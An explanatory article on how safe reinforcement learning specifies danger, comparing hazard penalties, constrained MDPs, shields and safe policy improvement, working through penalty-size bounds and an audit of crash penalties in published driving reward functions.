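# Specifying danger in reinforcement learning: one scalar reward, constrained Markov decision processes, shields and no-worsening guarantees

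## Four ways to tell a learning agent what is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever earns the highest total. Researchers have used the method to build superhuman Go players, control robots and fine-tune language models.

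Trial and error is a poor way to learn about things that must not happen. A designer who trains an agent to drive, dose a drug or carry parcels has to state which outcomes count as harm and how much harm is tolerable, in a form the training procedure can use. This work is called safe reinforcement learning, though *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) calls the word "safe" overloaded and lists four uses of it, from uncertainty about how the environment behaves to the ability to interrupt an agent. The literature offers four main ways to specify danger: in the reward, in a separate cost with a limit, in a component that blocks actions, or in a comparison with the system now in use.

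### States, actions, rewards and returns

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in a state *s*, a description of everything about the present that affects what can happen next. For a robot this might be its position, its battery charge and the people around it. The agent chooses an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*, and the agent receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), a single number. Training produces a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

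One reward is little to judge a policy by, since a profitable step can lead somewhere bad. Designers look at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one complete run of the task). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If an agent earns +1 on each of three successive steps and γ is 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The same rewards give a return of 1.75 when γ is 0.5 and 3 when γ is 1.

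Both the environment and the policy involve chance, so one policy can produce many different returns. The policy's score is the average of these returns, called the expected return J(π). If each of the three rewards arrives with probability 0.8, the expected return at γ = 0.9 is 0.8 × 2.71, or about 2.17, although no single run returns that amount. A rare disaster counts toward this average only in proportion to its probability. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole task of ordinary reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest J(π).

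### One delivery robot, four specifications

For example, a delivery robot might earn +1 for each parcel it delivers during a 20-step shift. A delivery through the market street takes one step, but the street is crowded, and each trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone. A delivery along the canal takes two steps and carries no risk of injury. For simplicity, γ is 1 and an injury does not interrupt the shift. If the reward counts only parcels, the best policy always uses the market street. It delivers 20 parcels per shift instead of the canal route's 10, and causes an expected 0.02 injuries.

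The designer can put the injuries into the reward as a hazard penalty. Let *c* be 1 on a step when the robot injures someone and 0 otherwise. The new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a)

and training goes on as before. The designer supplies one number, the penalty size λ, which acts as an exchange rate between parcels and injuries. At λ = 100 the market street still pays better, with an expected 20 − 2 = 18 against 10, and the canal becomes the better choice only when λ passes 500. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example, a collision penalty of −100 that an agent may accept because it expects more reward elsewhere. Working out the figure of 500 took a known accident rate, which a real designer seldom has. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this their main complaint: nobody can check, before training,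 that a given penalty corresponds to the safety requirement.

Their own proposal is to keep the injuries out of the reward altogether. The cost *c* gets its own running total, with expected value C(π), and the designer sets a limit *d*:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

An MDP with such a cost and limit is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Eitan Altman laid out the theory in 1999, and new training methods such as *SGPC* (2026) still start from the same formulation. The designer sets the limit, *d*, in units of harm. If *d* is 0.01 injuries per shift, the best plan makes ten trips through the market and five along the canal, delivering 15 parcels. A safety inspector can argue about 0.01 injuries per shift far more easily than about a penalty of 500. Ray and colleagues add that a cost for "do not physically strike a human" stays relevant when the robot changes jobs, whereas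 a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for another.

However, a limit above zero permits some harm. If a company runs a thousand of these robots for one shift a day, a limit of 0.01 allows ten injuries a day. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that no amount of catastrophic harm is acceptable and sets the limit at zero. Under that limit, the robot must always take the canal route. If every route in town carried some risk, the robot could comply only by staying in the depot.

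A limit can also apply to something other than an average. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, collects seven versions of the constraint. Some cap the expected total cost, as above, and another caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest require the cost to stay under its limit at every step with probability 1.

Rules for every step are also the province of the shield, which removes dangerous actions before the agent can carry them out. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) has a compact formula for it. A function S(s, a) equals 1 if the action is allowed in that state and 0 if it is not, and the robot follows

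π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

where Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Say there is a pedestrian just ahead, and the policy gives 0.6 to driving on, 0.3 to waiting and 0.1 to turning back. The shield forbids driving on. The robot now waits with probability 0.75 and turns back with probability 0.25. If the shield forbids every action, a default policy takes over.

With a shield, the reward needs no penalty, but the designer has to supply a rule, such as "never move within a metre of a person", and usually a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to a breach. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use the example of a car heading towards a cliff to explain why a model is needed. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing has yet gone wrong. Their model can be coarse, provided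 that it errs on the side of caution. If the delivery robot's model allows only for pedestrians who walk, the robot can obey its shield and still hit a child who runs.

The no-worsening constraint starts from a robot that already exists. The company has a policy in use, the baseline π₀, and records of what happened under it. Laroche and colleagues require of a replacement that

P( J(π) ≥ J(π₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

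where ζ is a small tolerated loss and δ a small probability of being wrong. The literature calls the method safe policy improvement. The designer supplies the baseline and the data, chooses ζ and δ, and leaves the reward as it was. The appeal is clearest where mistakes are slow to surface: Laroche and colleagues mention clinical tests and crop management, where a bad update could stay in force for years before anyone could judge its outcome.

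Suppose the present robot makes ten market trips and five canal trips per shift, and the reward subtracts 100 per injury. Its expected return is 15 − 1 = 14. With ζ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the replacement must have an expected return of at least 13.5 with 95 per cent probability. That percentage measures how sure the designer can be about the environment, given the records, not the chance of a shift without injuries. A replacement that always uses the market street has an expected return of 18, so it meets the requirement while doubling the injuries. Extra parcels can offset extra harm in the return, which is why Ray and colleagues consider any safety criterion inadequate if it uses only the return from one fixed reward.

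### The reward hypothesis

A hazard penalty changes only the reward, so it works with any algorithm that maximises expected return. The reward hypothesis also supports this approach. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces the hypothesis to 2004. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) also credits Michael Littman, and remarks that people in the field often take the generality of reward for granted. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's implicit assumptions.

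If the hypothesis is true, some reward function expresses both "do not injure people" and the parcel task. A separate cost or a shield might still be convenient, but designers would not need one to specify what they want.

Bowling and colleagues worked out when this holds. They take a goal to be a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a reward function of the standard kind can represent those preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

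- completeness: the preferences rank any two options, if only as equal;
- transitivity: they do not run in a circle;
- independence: mixing the same third possibility, at the same odds, into both options does not change their order;
- continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given middle one.

The fifth axiom concerns time. Adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

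A safety engineer is most likely to object to the continuity axiom. Suppose a designer ranks three shifts from best to worst: 20 parcels and nobody hurt, 10 parcels and nobody hurt, and a shift with an injury. Continuity implies that at some risk of injury, the designer would be indifferent between the safe 10 parcels and a gamble that yields either 20 parcels or the injury. A designer who holds that no number of parcels justifies any added risk to a person rejects the axiom, and no reward function represents that view. However, a company that sends vans into traffic already accepts some such exchange, even if nobody has written down the rate.

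The hypothesis supports constraints as well as penalties. Ray and colleagues point out that a cost function has the same mathematical form as a reward function, so if rewards can describe any goal, costs can describe a very wide range of constraints.

### Expression, training and timing

Arguments about these formulations can easily confuse three questions. One is whether a formulation can express the requirement. "At most 0.01 injuries per shift" can be written directly as a cost limit. "Never move within a metre of a person" can be written as a rule for a shield, but a limit on average cost approximates it only when the limit is zero. A no-worsening constraint on total reward can express neither requirement. Bowling and colleagues show that the preferences behind a CMDP can violate both independence and continuity, so a designer using penalties cannot count on finding a single reward equivalent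 to a given cost limit.

Training may still fail to find a policy that meets the requirement. Even a penalty of the right size can fail if the agent's estimates of future return are wrong in situations it has rarely met, a danger that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* names alongside bad scaling. Similarly, setting a cost limit does not always ensure that the trained policy will meet it. In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues list eighteen methods that learn by interacting with an environment under a limit on expected total cost. By their table, only six come with a theoretical guarantee that the policy is safe once training has converged.

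The methods also differ in when the safety requirement holds. An agent that learns about injuries from a penalty has to cause some first. In a simulator that is usually harmless, but Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world as more tasks involve people, whom simulators imitate badly. In the lava experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent moved through a slippery grid, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, while the shielded agents had few violations.

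Researchers differ on when a learning agent needs to be safe. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning to cover both learning and later use, whereas *SB-TRPO* addresses only the finished policy. The methods of Laroche and colleagues learn from existing records without touching the environment, so the new policy can cause harm only once it is in use. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes eighteen methods for expected-cost limits, one of which has a safety guarantee that covers training. Of the eight methods it lists for limits that do not change over time and must hold at every step with probability 1, seven have such a guarantee.

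## How large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of lava

The delivery robot stopped using the market street once the penalty for an injury passed 500. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot know such a figure before training. For a large class of problems, supporters of hazard penalties can answer this objection by proving that a sufficient penalty exists and that any larger one also works. The designer then only has to choose a penalty above the figure, which is easier than finding the exact figure.

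*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the firmest version of this proof. It considers a system without randomness, in which some states count as failures and the goal is the highest return among policies that never fail. It then replaces the ban on failing with a penalty subtracted from the reward. Above some finite penalty, the best policies for the new reward are exactly the best policies under the ban. Raising the penalty further doesn't change them, because a policy that never fails never incurs it. The proof assumes that once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within some fixed time.

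This result makes the objection to the continuity axiom much weaker. Even if no reward function represents a designer's refusal to trade risk for parcels, training only needs a reward whose best policy is the right one in a particular environment, and a penalty of 501 is enough for the delivery robot. The required penalty depends on the environment, however. If the city widened the market street and cut the risk to 1 in a million per trip, the threshold would rise to 500,000, and a robot with the old penalty would return to the market.

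*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) goes further and tries to calculate the size of the penalty from the environment. It argues that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that users of constrained methods typically set limits so high that harm remains frequent. It says designers "should simply aim to have a better reward function". The paper calls a policy safe if, from every starting state, the policy minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. The Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that always produces such a policy. The paper writes it as the reward for entering the unsafe state, so a larger penalty is a more negative number.

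### A chain of four states

In the paper's example, an agent starts in state s₀, next to the unsafe state s₁. The goal, s₃, is two moves away. Reaching s₁ or s₃ ends the episode. Action a₁ leads from s₀ to s₂, and from there either action leads to the goal. Action a₂ leads from s₀ to s₁. Each move earns a reward of −1, and there is no discounting.

The route to the goal has a return of −2. If entering the unsafe state s₁ earns −1 like any other move, the route to s₁ has a return of −1. The best policy is then to enter s₁ at once, only because that stops the losses sooner. With a reward of −1.5 for entering s₁, the agent still does better there than at the goal. The two routes tie when that reward is −2, and the agent heads for the goal when it is below −2.

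Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a general formula for this threshold:

R̄ = min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C }

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the diameter, the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that do eventually end it. C is the controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk:

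C = min over π₁ ≠ π₂ of max over s of | P(safe ending from s under π₁) − P(safe ending from s under π₂) |

Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs.

The threshold D/C comes from requiring the penalty to outweigh whatever an agent could gain by taking the risk, which is at most about D steps' worth of reward. The penalty counts only in proportion to the difference in risk, so if the safer policy lowers the chance of failure by 2 percentage points, it avoids only 2 per cent of the penalty on average. Dividing by C makes up for this. The delivery robot's threshold of 500 has the same form, 10 extra parcels divided by 0.02 extra injuries.

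In the chain, R_MIN is −1 and R_MAX is 0, since the reward is 0 after an episode ends. The longest route takes two steps, so D = 2. One action always leads to safety and the other never does, so C = 1. The formula gives (−1 − 0) × 2/1 = −2, which is correct.

### Adding slips to the chain

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call their bound, R̄, exact. By their theorem, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for unsafe states is below R̄, and unsafe if it is above R̄. Both claims can be tested on the chain because it includes a slip probability *p*. Action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1 − *p* and slips into s₁ with probability *p*. Action a₂ leads to s₁ with probability 1 − *p* and to s₂ with probability *p*. In s₂, a move reaches the goal with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise leaves the agent in s₂.

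Suppose *p* = 0.25. The agent then needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 moves on average to get from s₂ to the goal, so an episode that goes through s₂ has an expected return of −1 − 1.33 = −2.33. An episode that ends in s₁ returns *x*, the reward for entering it. One action gives a 75 per cent chance of going through s₂ and the other gives a 75 per cent chance of ending in s₁, so the agent takes the safer action whenever *x* is below −2.33. For any *p* under 0.5, the true threshold is −(2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

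The formula instead gives R̄ = −4, because D is still 2 but C has fallen to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A reward below −4 produces the safe policy, as the first half of the theorem states. The second half fails, because at *x* = −3 action a₁ has an expected return of −2.5 and a₂ has −2.83, so the agent chooses the safer action even though −3 is above R̄. The gap between the formula and the true threshold grows with the randomness. At *p* = 0.45, the formula gives −20, but the true threshold is −2.82.

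A plot by Nangue Tasse and colleagues already shows the discrepancy. They found that a smaller penalty, which leaves out D, also produced safe policies when *p* was close to 0.5, a result they describe as perhaps unexpected. The mistake is in the proof of the second half, which replaces a term that is never positive with a positive one.

The definition of C fails when two different policies carry the same risk from every state, as two equally safe routes around a wall would. The smallest gap is then zero, and the formula has no finite value. Even the chain contains such a pair, because the two actions do the same thing in s₂. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by counting only the "relevant" policies.

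Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) dropped the claim of exactness in the version of *ROSARL* they presented as a workshop poster, where diameter and controllability give only a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty. They add that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large environment. Ray and colleagues' complaint therefore still holds in a weaker form, because the right penalty exists but working it out can be harder than the task itself.

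Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent estimate the penalty while it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has assigned to any state, where a state's value is the return it expects from there. The reward for entering an unsafe state is the lowest value minus the highest. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) use this rule as their whole method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*. They point out that it can be used with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

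The rule can fail on the original chain. Without slips, and with exact value estimates, an agent that walks into s₁ and receives −1 values its starting state at −1. The highest value of any state is 0, so the difference is −1. The penalty therefore stays at −1, and the agent keeps walking into s₁. In tasks with a positive reward at the goal, the spread of values is wider, so the rule can set a larger penalty.

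### Discounting and the time to failure

The chain has no discounting, but most training does, and discounting makes delayed disasters look small. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out how much larger the penalty has to be as a result. They call a state irrecoverable if failure has not yet happened but can no longer be avoided, as when the car heading for the cliff is too close to stop. They assume that an agent in an irrecoverable state reaches an unsafe one within H steps, whatever it does, and then receives −C at every step for ever. (C is now the penalty and has nothing to do with controllability.)

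In the best case, the doomed agent collects the maximum reward r_max for H steps before the penalty starts. Its return is at most

[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least the minimum reward at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the first amount is less than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

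C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound becomes 1/γᴴ − 1. Designers often apply a crash penalty only once, at the moment of the crash. Dividing C by 1 − γ gives the equivalent one-time penalty.

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure H | C must exceed | As a single payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
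| 0.9 | 100 | about 37,600 | about 376,000 |

At γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away is discounted to less than 0.003 per cent of its size, so it has to be enormous to affect the agent's choices. Massiani and colleagues find the same exponential growth in their threshold, and warn that a short-sighted agent may need an extremely large penalty when the system fails slowly.

These figures are conservative because they compare the most reward a doomed agent could collect with the least a safe agent could collect. A much smaller penalty will do if safe driving earns about as much reward as reckless driving. The bound also needs a value for H, which a designer may know fairly well for a car's stopping distance but hardly at all for other kinds of harm.

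Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on four simulated robots that had to run forward. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah robot, touching the ground with its head. Their program recalculated C from the rewards received so far, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. It matched or beat the returns of several earlier safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. This was partly because the program also learned a model of the robot's motion, which let the agent practise on predicted falls before it had real ones. But the penalty also helped, since the same program had more violations with C set to 0.

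An agent can also be penalised for risk before a failure occurs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) train a classifier to predict the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times this probability from the reward at every step. They derive a lower bound on λ by assuming that the predicted risk rises linearly before a failure. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, a failure after 10 steps, an initial risk of zero and a danger threshold of 50 per cent, the bound is about 4.1. The guarantee depends on the classifier's accuracy and on the assumption that risk rises linearly.

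### Too small or too large

If an agent loses reward at every time step and lava ends the episode, too small a penalty for lava can make entering it the best policy. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) considers an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and receives zero reward after it dies. It proves that if all the agent's rewards are negative, the agent will take any action that leads to certain immediate death. Death is the worst possible outcome for this agent if its rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward does not change the best policy in a task of fixed length, but it can reverse the agent's behaviour when the agent can end the episode.

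Some designers deal with this by rewarding the agent for staying alive. The standard versions of the hopper, ant and humanoid, three of the robots that Thomas and colleagues used, add a constant "alive bonus" for each step on which the robot has not fallen. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus for their tests because it already puts part of the safety requirement into the task reward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a lava grid to show that a penalty can be too small or too large. An agent starts next to a square of lava and has to get round a wall to reach a goal. It earns +1 at the goal and −0.1 per step, and falling into the lava ends the episode. With probability 0.25, a random action replaces the one it chose. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the reward for entering the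 lava from −5 to 0 and recorded how often the trained agent fell in and how long training took to settle.

With small penalties, the agent settled on policies that often ended early in the lava. With large ones, it fell in less often but took longer to train. Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider the penalty that the agent estimated for itself a good balance between safety and training time. They also tested the self-estimating agent with slip probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, averaging results over 70 runs. Without slips, a fairly small penalty minimized failures. With more slips, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. Its failure rate still rose, which was unavoidable because it started beside the lava and could slip at any moment.

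Training slows because a single accident can deter the agent from a step that is usually harmless. In the lava grid, each new experience moves the estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards the latest result. If the penalty were −1,000 and the agent slipped into the lava once while taking such a step, the estimate for that step would drop by about 100. It would take 66 uneventful repeats to bring the estimate back to within 0.1 of its old level, and the agent would seldom try the step while its estimate was so low. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C at larger values, their robots likewise had substantially fewer violations and learned more slowly.

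Large penalties can also lead to poor exploration and badly conditioned calculations, according to Massiani and colleagues. Their theorem permits any penalty above a threshold, but they expect the smallest sufficient one to work best in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) still describes finding a feasibly computable lower bound on the penalty as a significant challenge. Without such a bound, the designer has to guess how large the penalty must be.

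An excessive penalty can also make an agent refuse the task. Suppose the canal route is not perfectly safe, and each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone. The delivery robot switches from the market to the canal at a penalty of about 503. At a penalty of 100,000, the expected loss from ten canal trips equals the reward for the ten parcels they deliver, and above that the robot does best to stay in the depot. A designer who wants canal deliveries has to choose a penalty between these two figures. Refusal cannot arise in the theory of Nangue Tasse and colleagues because they assume that a policy which never ends the episode has an unboundedly bad return, but many real machines can simply stop.

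### Harm that does not end the episode, lesser harms and tolerable risk

The Minmax theory applies only to unsafe states that end the episode, as lava does. A robot that bumps into someone usually keeps running. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their agent struggled to earn reward in a robot-navigation test where collisions did not end the episode. Penalties can still work in such cases. Massiani and colleagues note that their own theorem extends to failures the agent survives, because discounting limits how much it can earn afterwards, though the penalty threshold is higher.

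The theory also treats all harm alike. Nangue Tasse and colleagues observe that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby, and suggest giving different harms different fractions of the Minmax penalty. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks events by severity and makes each penalty a fixed multiple of the one below it. The multiple has to be large enough that a worse event always outweighs the lesser ones. If the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1 and the multiple is 100, the penalty is 10 for passing through a bad region, 1,000 for passing through a worse one, and 100,000 for ending the episode in the worst way. A learning agent then has to handle penalties that differ by a factor of a million, with all the difficulties of large penalties. The right multiple is also unknown in a learning problem.

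Even the correct penalty only makes the probability of harm as small as the environment allows. In the chain with *p* = 0.25, the policy that counts as safe still ends in the unsafe state one time in four, and the designer cannot tell this from the penalty. A designer who can accept at most a 1 per cent risk therefore has to measure the trained policy's risk separately. A penalty above the threshold can also be too strict, because the agent will accept any delay to reduce risk even slightly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse.

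*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) comes closer to letting the designer choose a level of safety. It deals with training methods that reward an agent for varying its actions. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so it is never perfectly safe. The paper proves that for any tolerance δ above zero, the best policy is safe to within δ once the penalty is large enough, but the theorem does not give the required size.

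Holding risk to a chosen level is harder when the environment is random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which the agent should avoid every action whose risk of eventual failure is at least *p*. They write *q* for the minimum chance that such an action leads to failure within H steps, and their condition on the penalty divides by *q*γᴴ − *p*. They note that *q* cannot be larger than *p*, so the divisor is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no positive penalty satisfies the condition. Suppose, for example, that the limit is 5 per cent and two actions carry risks of 4.9 and 5.1 per cent. A penalty large enough to rule out the second action because of that small difference would also strongly discourage the first, and would push the agent towards any option with less risk still. Massiani and colleagues, whose theorem is the best argument for penalties, conclude that penalties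 alone are ill-suited to tasks in which some risk is allowed.

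## What published driving rewards say a crash is worth

A large enough penalty keeps an agent out of danger in theory, but researchers who train cars to drive have mostly picked the penalty by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers. For nine of them, they worked out how often a car could crash before its expected return fell below that of a car that never left its parking space.

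### Nineteen papers and eight checks

The sample of 19 papers includes every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues could find at a top conference or journal in robotics or machine learning, plus some from respected venues devoted to driving. They chose ten for close study, arbitrarily by their own account. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. Knox and colleagues got the details for the other nine from the authors.

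They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault:

- it pays for a style of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged;
- it ranks two drives in the opposite order from the one people agree on;
- it tolerates more risk than people do;
- it has a loophole that trained agents exploit.

The other four are warning signs: a missing consideration, a consideration counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

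In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward clearly favoured a particular style of driving. One penalised every lane change, although changing lanes may be the best way to avoid a pedestrian. Eight of the research teams explained how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained car drove satisfactorily. A crash penalty chosen this way depends on the simulator, the algorithm and the length of training.

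### A crash halfway, or a parked car

To check how the reward functions rank drives, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They added up each car's rewards, without discounting, under nine of the ten reward functions, leaving out one because crashes seem to be impossible in its task. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes the higher return.

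One of the seven rewards comes from the 2017 paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress, plus a little for gaining speed. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the reward subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for swerving completely out of the lane. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h receives a total reward of 501, while a parked car receives 0.

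Completing the route earns a reward of 1,003. A crash ends the drive and the agent loses the rest of that reward, so it still has a reason to avoid crashing. But a car that crashed halfway on every trip would score higher than one that stayed parked.

### The indifference point

The other two reward functions rank the parked car between the crash and a successful trip. By the continuity axiom, some mixture of successes and crashes must then be exactly as good as staying parked. Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point. If *q* is the probability that a trip ends in a crash, and G is the return of each kind of trip, the two options are equal when

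(1 − q) · G_success + q · G_crash = G_parked

Solving for *q* gives

q = (G_success − G_parked) / (G_success − G_crash)

One of the two reward functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, in which a car must cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 for each 0.2-second step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a left turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

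- A successful turn returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway returns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- A car that stands still until the 20-second time limit returns −1.

Driving and staying put therefore have the same expected return when the crash probability is 1.8/10.9 = 0.165 per turn, or about one turn in six. At that rate, the car makes 5.06 successful turns for each crash. Counting the crash itself as half a turn gives 5.56 turns of 20 metres, or about 110 metres per collision. A car that averages more than this between crashes has a higher expected return than one that stays put.

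The result changes with how the parked car is scored, but not enough to make the reward function acceptable. With the 60-second limit that Isele and colleagues used where the view was blocked, and the same 4-second turn, the indifference point falls to 47 metres per collision. If standing still carried no penalty, it would rise to 260 metres.

The strictest of the nine reward functions belongs to *LeTS-Drive*, a 2019 paper by Cai and colleagues about driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where *v* is the speed in metres per second, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix by Knox and colleagues prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed. The correct value, about −2,342, gives the published 1.02 km.)

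Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for human drivers and found that none of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the reward function in *LeTS-Drive*, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues say that one of the nine, which was for a racing video game, should not be judged by road standards.

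The human estimates are rough. Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre for 16- and 17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, another study's estimate of how much drunk driving raises the risk. Police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count. People also drive much of their distance on open roads, while the car in the example drives all of its 20 metres at an intersection. Both differences exaggerate the gap, but together they would have to account for a factor of 2,000 for even the strictest reward function to match the estimate for drunk teenagers.

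### Why designers keep the penalty low

Designers can reply that they set penalties to make training work, not to state what a crash is worth. An agent that is still learning crashes constantly. Under a severe penalty, staying still would earn it more reward than driving, so it would learn to stay still and never get the practice it needs. *DriveMind* (2025) gives some support for this. In its comparisons, agents whose only reward was a penalty for collisions tended to stay still, and a reward that combined progress with large safety penalties often produced overly conservative driving.

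For the intersection reward, the right collision penalty depends on the agent's skill. The table gives the largest penalty at which crossing still has a higher expected return than waiting, with the rest of the reward unchanged.

| Turns that end in a crash | Distance per collision | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 30 m | 2.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 190 m | 17 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 km | 179 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 km | 180,000 |

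The last row is roughly the drunk teenager's standard. The actual penalty of 10 already discourages a beginner who crashes on every second turn, but holding a driver to even the teenager's standard would take a penalty 18,000 times larger.

Knox and colleagues accept that a severe penalty can leave the agent stuck, but they argue for handling this in training and keeping the reward function that defines the task fixed. A penalty low enough for a beginner is far too low for a competent driver, so it would otherwise have to rise as the agent improved. They suggest setting the task's penalty to match the risk that people would accept on real roads. Training could then begin with a smaller penalty and raise it gradually to that value, or begin with a policy that already drives fairly well. They leave testing this to later work. A final penalty of 180,000 could still slow learning and cause numerical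 problems, as large penalties do.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Hand-set penalties remained common. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the papers they reviewed added up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They describe an obstacle blocking a car's path. A person would wait, but the agent may choose to crash because the penalties for lack of progress eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. The only method they found for validating a reward function was a set of eight manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

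Under some newer rewards, a car that crashes and then reaches its goal still scores higher than a parked car. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses +1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision, and the drive continues after a crash. A car that hits one other vehicle and then arrives has a return of 0.25, compared with 0 for a parked car.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 100 points for completing a route. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49, compared with 0 for a car that never moves. The penalty is deliberately small so that starting to drive would not lower the agent's score early in training. In tests, CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, an earlier system with a more complicated reward, but CaRL also trained on 30 times as much data.

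A lenient reward can even produce a very careful driver. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, where every vehicle learns by driving among the others. The policy averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. They gave each vehicle random reward weights for collisions, progress and other terms, and the policy received those weights as inputs, so a user can make the trained policy more cautious or aggressive by changing them.

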